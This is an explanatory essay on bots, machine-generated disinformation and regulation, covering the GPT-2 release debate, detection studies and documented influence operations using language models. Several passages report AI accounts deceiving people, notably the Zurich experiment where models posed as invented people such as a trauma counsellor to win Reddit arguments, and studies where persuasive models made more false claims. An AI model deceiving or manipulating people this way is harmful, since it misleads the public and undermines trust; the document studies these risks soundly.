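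The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations working abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Internet Research Agency could not have invoked them from St Petersburg. Americans who wanted to read its posts might have had a claim, since the Court ruled in 1965 that the Post Office could not make people ask in writing to receive mail it had classed as communist propaganda.

### Singapore and Europe

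Singapore's constitution guarantees free speech to citizens but lets Parliament impose restrictions it considers "necessary or expedient" for purposes such as security and public order. This gives judges much less room to strike down restrictions than the First Amendment does. When The Online Citizen and the Singapore Democratic Party challenged their correction orders, the Court of Appeal ruled that the power to issue such orders was constitutional. An American court would probably have treated the orders as compelled speech, since in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

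Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression if they are prescribed by law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg weighs the severity of a restriction against the reasons for it, and leaves governments some discretion. Regulating content does not by itself subject a law to a test that few laws survive.

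The court has nevertheless protected people who spread falsehoods. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), it ruled for a lawyer whom Ukraine had convicted for distributing copies of a forged newspaper that reported the president's death during an election. He had not written the article, and the court held that Article 10 covers passing on information even when people strongly suspect it is untrue. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), it ruled for a local candidate after Polish judges, who had 24 hours to decide, ordered him to correct and apologise for statements in a campaign booklet. An operator who shared a stranger's mistake could rely on these rulings much more than the Fresno worker, who invented both the lie and the neighbours.

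Rules about bots in campaigns would be more likely to survive a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights than in American courts. In 2013 the European court upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, accepting that the ban protected public debate from distortion by wealthy groups. A government could similarly argue that bots distort public debate, whether or not their posts are false. A rule that only requires a label, such as Germany's, should be easier to justify, although enforcement would have to respect anonymity. In 2021 the court ruled against Austria because its judges had ordered a newspaper to identify anonymous commenters without first weighing their interests.

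## How did text-generating models enter the debate?

The laws and proposals of 2017 and 2018 mostly assumed that a person wrote the words and that software copied or promoted them. In *Future elections may be swayed by intelligent, weaponized chatbots*, Neudert (2018), who worked on Oxford's computational propaganda project, wrote that most bots still answered keywords with stock replies, but predicted that within a few years bots would pick out susceptible users, approach them in private chats and argue with them. Operators could build such bots with language software that companies like Google and Amazon already offered to outside developers.

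### Warnings before 2019

The European Commission's April 2018 paper on disinformation described three stages: creation, amplification (which included bots) and sharing by users. On creation, it noted that most known cases had involved written articles and named cheap fake pictures and video as the new danger. It did not discuss software that writes text. The closest it came was reporting a public consultation in which most respondents wanted platforms to tell users when a bot had "generated or spread" something.

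Two months earlier, 26 researchers had gone further in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They considered technology that already existed or that they thought plausible within five years. They wrote that people still controlled many political bots by hand, that the rest used very simple automation, and that it was unclear how far bots had shaped public opinion. But they expected software to write and publish fake news stories, as it already did with routine reports on sport and finance. In one scenario, a campaign sends personalised messages to individual voters in swing districts. In another, a "denial-of-information attack", bots fill a channel with so much false or distracting material that people struggle to find anything real.

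The reasoning behind these scenarios came from computer security. Careful writing takes time, so a criminal who wants passwords has to choose between sending a crude email to a million people and writing a careful one to a single target. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would remove this trade-off. They cited a program built by researchers at the security firm ZeroFox, which wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests and persuaded many people to click on a link. Getting a click is much easier than winning a vote, so the program's success was weak evidence about propaganda, though it was good evidence about phishing.

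### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it

GPT-2 is a generative text model, a program that learns from existing text and writes new text in response to a prompt. The research organisation OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The program writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word, so it tends to continue in the style of its prompt. Given the opening of a news report, it usually writes more of the report. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced several paragraphs of plausible science reporting, although it gave the unicorns four horns. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were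 reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, listed four ways to misuse such a system:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts for social media
- automating spam and phishing messages

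OpenAI argued that text-generating models like its own were reducing the cost of producing fake content and running disinformation campaigns. It published a small version of its model but withheld the full one, the training code and the data. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. A footnote suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misusing such systems, as some had proposed for deepfakes. Such penalties would fall on the person who misused the text, whether or not a bot posted it.

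Many people remember OpenAI as having called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but the phrase does not appear in the announcement.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a model in steps, smallest version first, to watch for misuse. The February version had 124 million parameters, and OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It justified the May release partly by noting that many other groups could already train a model of that size. It also gave the larger versions early to four universities and institutes under legal agreements. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, studied how extremists might use the model, while researchers at the University of Texas worked on detecting its output.

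Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staff had watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was building tools to do so, and those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. The talk had mostly followed press coverage and had faded by May.

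People on public forums had done little with the versions of GPT-2 they already had. This was reassuring about amateurs but showed very little about governments, which do not plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but acknowledged that they could not observe such groups well. The lack of activity on the forums also made it impossible to tell whether withholding the full model had prevented any misuse.

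### Was it hype?

The press covered the announcement widely, and many AI researchers disliked it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described it as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quoted Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, who complained that journalists had seen the large model before publication while no researcher he knew of had. His complaint was fair, because OpenAI was asking other researchers to accept a claim about danger that they could not test.

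Another complaint was that GPT-2 was nothing special because it was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published the year before. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, thought this missed the point, because the public cares about what a tool can do and showing that something is possible is often the hard step. The improvement was also large on some tests. On LAMBADA, which measures how well a program predicts a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, where lower is better, compared with a previous record of 99 and about 1 to 2 for people.

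The low cost of training an equivalent model supported the objection that withholding was pointless. Howard estimated that a group could do it in a month on 80 rented graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 including the cost of mistakes. The project that included the Internet Research Agency could have paid for that with less than a tenth of its monthly budget in 2016. Withholding the model therefore kept it from hobbyists and small laboratories, but not from the foreign governments that Howard considered most likely to abuse it.

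In August 2019 two students from Brown University published a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, partly to show that they could. OpenAI released the full version of its own model three months later. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a copy, but decided after talking to other researchers not to publish it.

Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that governments have to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because viewers trusted photographs, whereas people today know that anyone can edit a picture.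 Zhang concluded that OpenAI should publicise the model as widely as possible, and that secrecy would damage the open culture that had helped the field advance quickly. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

Zhang's argument is strong for a single fake article but much weaker for a large number of fake comments. A reader who knows about GPT-2 can doubt any one of 500 comments supporting a policy but still can't tell from that how many real people support it. Doubt also does harm. Brundage and colleagues had warned that lower trust online would help authoritarian governments and political groups that thrive on distrust, even if nobody believed the fakes.

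Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He thought the main danger was astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support. He expected a copy of the model to appear within months, but thought that refusing to publish would push lawmakers and researchers to prepare. Howard was undecided. He saw the same benefit and compared it to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn others before publishing the details. But he also thought that people without access would understand the tools less and have fewer means of defence.

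By August opinion had softened a little. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, who said withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little in this case but had set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute released its own text generator, Grover, in stages, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

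### Clark's testimony

On 13 June 2019 Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, appeared before the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing that was mostly about deepfake video. The chairman, Adam Schiff, opened with clips of a cloned voice and a face swap, according to the committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). He also imagined a troll farm that used text-generating algorithms to write false stories faster than journalists could check them. Clint Watts, a fellow of the organisation that ran Hamilton 68, dealt almost entirely with fake audio and video.

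Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the committee that OpenAI had worried GPT-2 could be used to produce literal fake news, impersonate people who had written a lot online, and generate "troll-grade propaganda" for social networks. The last phrase described the work of the Internet Research Agency's staff more closely than that of bots. Clark admitted that OpenAI had not known how to gather systematic evidence about the threat or weigh it against the benefits of publication. In his spoken statement, he called AI an accelerant of an existing problem, not its cause.

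He doubted that technical controls on AI would work, because the methods that produce fake media also have many good uses. Controls on the surrounding systems seemed more promising to him. For example, a telephone company can make phone numbers harder to fake, which hinders scammers who imitate voices. He advised platforms to use fake-content detectors together with other evidence, such as signs of automation in the uploader's account data.

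One of Clark's proposals, misleadingly named "Verified Human", would have checked content rather than account holders. If someone posted a picture straight from a phone's camera, the platform would confirm that nobody had altered it on the way. If the origin was unclear, the platform would attach a prominent label such as "information provenance unknown". The idea suits photographs and video, but a phone can't show whether its owner wrote a paragraph or pasted it from GPT-2. The proposal therefore did least for generated text, which Clark's employer had just made easier to produce.

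Clark wanted elected officials involved because he thought a society's health depends on how it treats truth. But he distinguished between helping people get information that is "deemed true", for instance through public education and labels of origin, and making speech itself true, which he considered full of risks and ambiguity. A ban on bots that post falsehoods has the second aim. Singapore's correction orders, which Parliament had approved a month earlier, combine the two, since they give readers more information by forcing the speaker to publish it. Under either aim, someone still has to decide what counts as true, but a wrong label does less damage than the wrongful removal of a post.

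### The machine persona

Two months later, in *The Coming Automation of Propaganda*, Adkins and Hibbard (2019), two cyber officers in the US Air Force, described what combining text generators with fake accounts might look like. They complained that the word "bots" suggested an army of machines, when most foreign manipulation was still slow and expensive human work. They proposed the term "machine persona" for an AI system that imitates a live user to push a message. Unlike a conventional bot, which repeats or shares a message, a machine persona would read the discussion and reply to it.

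In Adkins and Hibbard's scenario, somebody posts a fake video of New York police officers beating a young man from a minority group to death. Machine personas then take over the discussion on Reddit, provoking opponents, encouraging extremists and promoting comments that threaten the police. When users point out that the video is fake, the personas downvote them and accuse them of helping a cover-up, until the doubters feel like an unwelcome minority. Real users carry the story to Facebook and Twitter. Adkins and Hibbard thought one talented person could do all of this without a government's help.

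The scenario is fiction, and they granted that some of the technology might exist only as prototypes. Much of the damage in it comes from votes, which simple software could already cast, as Druking's program had on Naver. The new element is software that argues with doubters, which previously required a human troll for each conversation.

### From counting accounts to the cost of writing

Before 2019, researchers and legislators mainly asked how many accounts were automated. GPT-2 drew attention to the work of writing the posts. According to leaked documents, the Agency required each worker to tweet fifty times a day. Suppose a worker using GPT-2 took ten seconds to judge each draft (an invented figure) and rejected half of them, which matches OpenAI's estimate for familiar subjects. Each approved post would then take 20 seconds, and the worker could approve 1,440 in eight hours. The real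 gain would have been smaller, because GPT-2 had no information about events after its training and trolls have to follow the news. Solaiman and colleagues found that producing convincing messages consistently still took a lot of human oversight.

Those 1,440 posts would also all be different. Platforms and researchers had often found networks because many accounts posted the same words. Zelikman pointed out that the fake comments sent to the American communications regulator in favour of ending net neutrality had been detected because they followed nearly identical templates. People can write varied comments, but only slowly, whereas a text generator can produce them as quickly as a template produces near copies. Fakes are then hardest to detect where text is almost the only evidence, as on a government comment page, which has no followers or posting history to examine.

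Cheap, varied text did not affect every earlier proposal equally:

| Earlier rule or method | Effect of cheap generated text |
|---|---|
| Detectors that rely on wording | Weaker, because the wording no longer looks scripted |
| Twitter's ban on similar posts from several accounts | Weaker, because each account can word the message differently |
| Twitter's ban on coordinated likes, retweets and follows | Unchanged, because these actions involve no writing |
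| Labels for automated accounts | Unchanged for accounts that software runs, but useless if a worker pastes in the text by hand |
| Bans on bots that post falsehoods | Weaker, because fact-checkers face more claims in more versions |
| Facebook's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Mostly unchanged, because it depends on who controls the accounts |

Labelling laws would also be easier to apply to posts written by text-generating models. Under California's law, an operator would find it harder to argue that such posts were "the result of a person".

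Rules based on behaviour held up best. Solaiman and colleagues reported that large platforms relied heavily on metadata, such as the timing of messages and the links between accounts, and concluded that cheaper writing alone would not be enough to enable major misuse. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it was justifying a release, but the conclusion fits how Facebook and Twitter had found most of the networks they removed. It is less reassuring for outside researchers, who had to rely more on the posts themselves.

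### New norms for publishing research

The bot bills had addressed operators and platforms, but concern that text-generating models would lower the cost of writing disinformation brought the models' developers into the debate. Brundage and colleagues had already asked in 2018 whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. They also suggested letting customers use a model through a central service without giving them a copy, but warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to protect commercial secrets.

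GPT-2 was a test case for these ideas. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories tell one another about unpublished work, because OpenAI had been unable to find out how close others were to copying GPT-2. Without that knowledge, a laboratory cannot tell whether a delay will gain a month or a year. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not have to fear losing access after an unflattering report. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some researchers still recommended staged release, but it had failed for the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered the model as a hosted service.

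A publication norm binds only those who accept it, and a single developer who ignores it can make a model public. The norm can allow time to prepare other defences, but it cannot replace a rule about accounts.

### Proof of personhood

Once text is easy to generate, an operator who wants to fake a crowd mainly needs accounts. Several writers therefore proposed requiring users to prove that they are human, or at least that they do not hold many other accounts, an idea now known as proof of personhood. This shifts the burden to users, whereas bot detection leaves platforms to find the machines.

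Brundage and colleagues mentioned the simplest version, in which a platform ties each account to the holder's offline identity. The European Commission preferred a voluntary system with "verified pseudonyms", so that users could choose to deal only with people who had identified themselves. Zelikman thought verified but anonymous accounts were the likely outcome. Adkins and Hibbard described a mechanism for this, in which a third party checks that a person is entitled to an account and confirms this to the platform cryptographically, without passing on the person's name.

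Such a rule would have covered trolls as well as bots. An Agency worker who had to run ten Twitter accounts would have needed ten verified identities. The proposals had obvious weaknesses, most of which their supporters named. People can sell verified accounts or rent them out. Americans would distrust a government-run registry, and a private one would have to satisfy many countries' laws. Adkins and Hibbard answered that an imperfect system would be good enough if it made a fake crowd prohibitively expensive.

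The idea has advanced since then, but no version is normally required for posting. In 2024, researchers including some from OpenAI and Microsoft proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person only one credential, and different websites could not link the same holder's accounts. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, issues a similar credential after scanning a person's irises, and regulators in several countries have restricted it over privacy concerns. A 2024 European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026 and allows holders to use pseudonyms.

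X took a cruder approach and sold verification by subscription. In 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, defended the policy as the only realistic way to deal with swarms of AI bots. At 8 dollars a month each, 500 verified accounts cost 4,000 dollars a month, which would deter a spammer but not a government.

Verification that is easy to pass excludes few operators, but stricter checks exclude some real people, such as those without documents or those who fear that the credential's issuer will reveal who they are. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007, until its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012 for restricting free expression. Even a perfect credential shows only that a person holds the account, and that person can still paste in text written by a model.

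## Were the warnings about machine-written disinformation borne out?

The warnings of 2018 and 2019 made four claims: that programs would write falsehoods people believed, that neither readers nor software would spot the text, that propagandists would use it, and that it would shift opinion. By the end of 2026 there was strong evidence that language models could write believable propaganda and that governments and commercial firms were using them. Detection worked on only some kinds of text. Experiments had shown that models could change people's minds, but nobody had measured how much covert campaigns had shifted opinion.

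### Stories about a North Korean ship

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain ran one of the first tests in the summer of 2019. They gave the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which anyone could then download, the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The program wrote 20 continuations, and they kept the three most convincing. They showed 500 people either the real article or one of the generated versions. Their essay for Foreign Affairs, reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, reported that between 58 and 72 percent of readers found the generated story credible, depending on the version, compared with 83 percent for the real one. Readers were about as willing to share the least credible version as the real article.

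Every version opened with the same two genuine paragraphs, so the experiment measured only how much the generated text that followed reduced credibility, which was by 11 to 25 points. Kreps and McCain thought a propagandist would work similarly, writing the central lie and having the program fill in the rest. The generated text was often poor. The study's *Appendix* (2020) reproduces the three texts, one of which described Representative Ted Lieu as the chairman of a nonexistent committee. Another misidentified "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

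Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without picking the best outputs. Three sizes of GPT-2 each generated 300 stories, a script removed stray advertisements, and 200 people per model rated the stories' credibility from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. Some readers complained of fake news, and one objected that the story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but no commenter suggested that a program had written the stories.

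Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested propaganda more directly in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, the text generator that Oren Etzioni's institute released in stages. It was as large as the full GPT-2 but was trained only on news articles, and it could write a story to fit a given headline, website and date. The team used it to write new versions of articles from known propaganda sites, based on their headlines and other details. Raters scored the originals 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's versions 2.42. They preferred the human articles when the originals came from reputable news sites.

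Much of Grover's advantage over the original articles was probably stylistic, because raters were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. Grover's articles also strayed further from their headlines than the originals did, which would matter to anyone paying for a particular message. Cost was no obstacle, since Zellers and colleagues spent about $35,000 on data and training.

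### A thousand comments on Medicaid

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate, tried the same technology on a working government website. Harvard University (2020) reported that he had been studying how advocacy groups influence legislation and had realised how easily bots could flood the online forms federal agencies use to collect public comments. He chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

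*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss further trained the smallest GPT-2 on 18,896 comments from earlier consultations in 17 states, after changing names and places to their Idaho equivalents. The model produced 179,034 comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001, which a bot submitted over four days. The site blocked his computer after 897, so the bot sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The bot's submissions made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the consultation received. Weiss told the agency once the consultation closed, and it agreed to disregard his comments.

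Weiss also asked 108 people who had passed a short qualifying test to tell his bot's comments from comments written by people. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They labelled 69 percent of the bot's comments and 67 percent of the human comments as human. Several of the bot's comments included an invented personal history, and every rater thought a person had written the one from "a physician and health educator".

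Weiss's comparison was the 2017 consultation on net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments, many of them built from templates. One template had eight slots with three interchangeable phrases for each, enough for 6,561 versions of a sentence. At least ten comments were submitted under the name "Elvis Presley". In 2021 the New York Attorney General concluded that 18 million of the comments were fake. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by broadband companies and that a single college student in California, who supported net neutrality, had apparently sent about 7.7 million. Weiss, writing before the investigation ended, had attributed the overwhelming majority of the fakes to the campaign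 for repeal.

So people could already send millions of fake comments without a language model, though a model would have made the fakes harder to recognise. Weiss's evidence doesn't fully support his title, because he tested only human readers. Two of his printed examples begin with the same sentence, about a waiver that "has problems as it is currently written", so a search for repeated sentences would have found some of his fakes. But it would also have found comments from real people who had copied an advocacy group's letter.

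Whether such comments do much damage is less clear. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a study in the Administrative Law Review, did not consider them a crisis for regulators, although it recommended precautions. Because a consultation is not a vote, submitting the same argument a thousand times does not make it stronger. But Weiss argued that agencies must consider every relevant comment, so a flood of plausible ones wastes their time and weakens public confidence. He recommended CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that are hard for software to solve, or a code sent to the commenter's phone or email. He opposed criminal penalties because he thought they would deter researchers more than anonymous operators.

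### Spotting the text

OpenAI's best detector in 2019 identified the full GPT-2's output with about 95 percent accuracy, on a test set of half human and half generated text. The base rate matters here as much as it did for Botometer. If one post in a hundred came from a model and the detector was wrong 5 percent of the time on both human and generated posts, people would have written 84 percent of the posts it flagged.

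The figure also depended on favourable conditions. Accuracy fell on short passages and passed 90 percent only at about 70 words, longer than most tweets. Some detectors did little better than chance when the generator chose words by a method they had not trained on. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover could identify its own articles 92 percent of the time, while the best other program managed 73 percent, and they took this as a reason to publish strong generators. But Grover had trained on 5,000 examples of the output it was looking for, and a platform facing a new operator would start with none. With only a few dozen or a few hundred examples, supplemented with articles from a smaller version of Grover, accuracy was about 78 percent.

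Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of the groups to which OpenAI gave early access, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing. The detector Grover then missed most of the model's output, but it almost never flagged human text. They argued that Grover could still be useful, because if it flagged even one or two percent of a network's posts, that would be grounds for suspecting the whole network. This method suits a platform that can already see which accounts belong together.

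Better models made general detection harder for a time. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26 percent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. That year a Stanford team tested seven detectors on essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language, and on average the detectors flagged 61 percent as machine-written. Any rule that removed accounts on such evidence would have fallen hardest on such writers.

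Practised readers do much better. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used ChatGPT for writing voted on 300 articles and misjudged one. In another experiment that year, people chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a character. Long articles thus give an attentive reader evidence to judge by, but the 2019 warning has held for short replies from unfamiliar accounts.

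### Propagandists adopt the models

Propagandists were slower to adopt language models than many had feared. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network whose accounts used computer-generated faces, but publicly documented operations that relied on generated text remained rare until 2023. GPT-2 needed a lot of supervision. Solaiman and colleagues could not say when somebody would offer an easy public interface, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022, but they expected the threat to grow once one existed.

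Two months later, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, with predictions based partly on a 2021 workshop. They expected more propagandists, more work for firms that run campaigns for hire, larger campaigns, and fewer campaigns discovered through copied text. They also thought models would help writers who did not know the language or culture of their target.

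In September 2023, DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, the Clemson researchers who had sorted the Internet Research Agency's accounts, worked with two colleagues to compare the site's articles from before and after the change. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the change, and survey respondents found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study is the best evidence that a real operation benefited from a model, but it did not measure how many readers the site gained.

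Most of the other evidence comes from companies that found operators among their own customers:

| Made public | Operator | What the model did | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company | Wrote and translated comments and articles, and helped with code | None above category 2 of 6 |
| October 2024 | Unknown, supporting Republican candidates | Wrote replies for 686 accounts on X | More than 130,000 posts |
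| April 2025 | A commercial firm with several clients | Wrote comments and decided when more than 100 accounts should like, share or reply | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral posts |
| October 2026 | Iran | Supported seven invented Western journalists | Almost 100 published articles |
| October 2026 | Russia | Mostly wrote reports to a superior | Category 5 of 6 |

The categories come from a scale that Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised to measure how far an operation spreads. A category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. At category 5 prominent people amplify it, and at category 6 it prompts a policy response or creates a risk of violence.

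OpenAI gave the Russian operation of 2026 its highest rating up to then, but generated text seems to have contributed little to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an invented researcher who fronted a fake think tank, the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI in most cases did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the center's published material was original research by staff in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the recorded successes are the operators'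 own claims to a superior, whom they had reason to impress.

Dark Clark was closer to the Internet Research Agency than to a bot network, because both recruited people who didn't know what they were part of. The Agency had drawn Americans to rallies, and Dark Clark recruited researchers. A rule requiring labels on automated accounts would not have affected either operation.

Other operations used generated text for the purposes people had predicted. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reported that in August the company banned Russian accounts that had combined generated posts with a fake index of national "sovereignty".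 The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that an Iranian network posted more after war began between Iran and the United States.

These reports give a partial count because a developer sees only what happens on its own service. It has to learn about the effects from other sources. The network of 686 accounts moved from OpenAI's models to a version of Meta's Llama that its operator could run unsupervised, and Linvill and Warren's centre at Clemson found it by studying the posts. Operators who use open models from the start never appear in a developer's report. Companies also sell such systems to governments. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, that described software for building personas and tailoring messages to individual targets, along with profiles of 117 members of the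 American Congress. The company denied running such operations.

The forecast that propagandists would use language models came true about four years after GPT-2. In the documented cases, models have mostly reduced the effort needed for work that propagandists already did, including office work.

### Did the text change anyone's mind?

The first experiments suggested that believable text did not necessarily persuade readers. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, had GPT-2 write immigration stories from the openings of articles by the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. People found the stories credible, especially when the slant matched their politics, but none of the stories changed their attitudes to immigration.

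Some readers also saw a disclaimer that the text was AI-generated, so the study is one of the few from the period that tested a label. Kreps and colleagues reported that the disclaimer lowered Democrats' trust in the Huffington Post version and that Republicans readily accepted the disclaimer on that version. It made no difference to Democrats reading the Fox News version, which they already distrusted.

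Kreps and McCain warned against taking too much comfort from this. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that the Internet Research Agency had tried to entrench attitudes more than to change them, and that a flood of dubious stories might make people stop listening. A survey that measures changes in opinion would miss both effects.

A later experiment on narrower beliefs had a different result. Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers at Stanford and Georgetown had used a predecessor of ChatGPT to write articles that swayed Americans almost as much as real Russian and Iranian propaganda. The full study, published in 2024, surveyed 8,221 people. Among those who read no article, 24 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original articles and 44 percent of those who read the generated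 ones. The generated articles were as persuasive as the originals when a person improved the prompts or discarded weak outputs. Most of the claims were about subjects on which few Americans have firm views, such as drone strikes in the Middle East, which probably explains why opinions changed here but not on immigration. The researchers also questioned people immediately after they had read the articles.

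In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Talking to a model changed opinions considerably more than reading a message it had written. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false than in the less persuasive models' replies.

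In a study published in *Nature* the same month, a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect that earlier studies had found for political advertisements. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate shifted by about 10 points. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system and had agreed to do so for several minutes. Eady and colleagues could not rule out an effect as small as the American one for Russian trolls in 2016.

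Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to a covert test. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, some in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

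According to the researchers' draft, the personalised replies earned deltas 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. Nobody on the forum had suggested that the accounts were using AI. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained that it had manipulated people without their consent. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

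The Zurich figures are the strongest sign that undisclosed AI accounts can persuade real people in an ordinary online discussion, but the setting was unusually favourable, because people post on ChangeMyView when they are willing to reconsider. The accounts could also claim any experience that helped the argument, which an honest human commenter cannot do, so their advantage over human commenters came partly from lying. As in the *Science* experiment, personal information about the target made almost no difference. That counts against the forecasts of 2018, in which messages written for individual voters were the main danger, although a smaller study in 2025 found that GPT-4 argued better when it knew its opponent's background.

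No study has measured the effect of an actual operation that used generated propaganda. Eady and colleagues used a survey to study the Agency's posts, but no comparable survey has covered DCWeekly's readers or the users who encountered the 686 accounts on X.

### Is writing the bottleneck?

Some researchers think the warnings wrongly focused on the production of falsehoods. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown because falsehoods had always been plentiful. Most people see few of them and get their news from established outlets, and the minority who seek them out can already find more than they can read, so more articles would not have enlarged the audience. The Twitter data from 2016 fits this argument, since a few very busy accounts posted most of the links to fake news sites.

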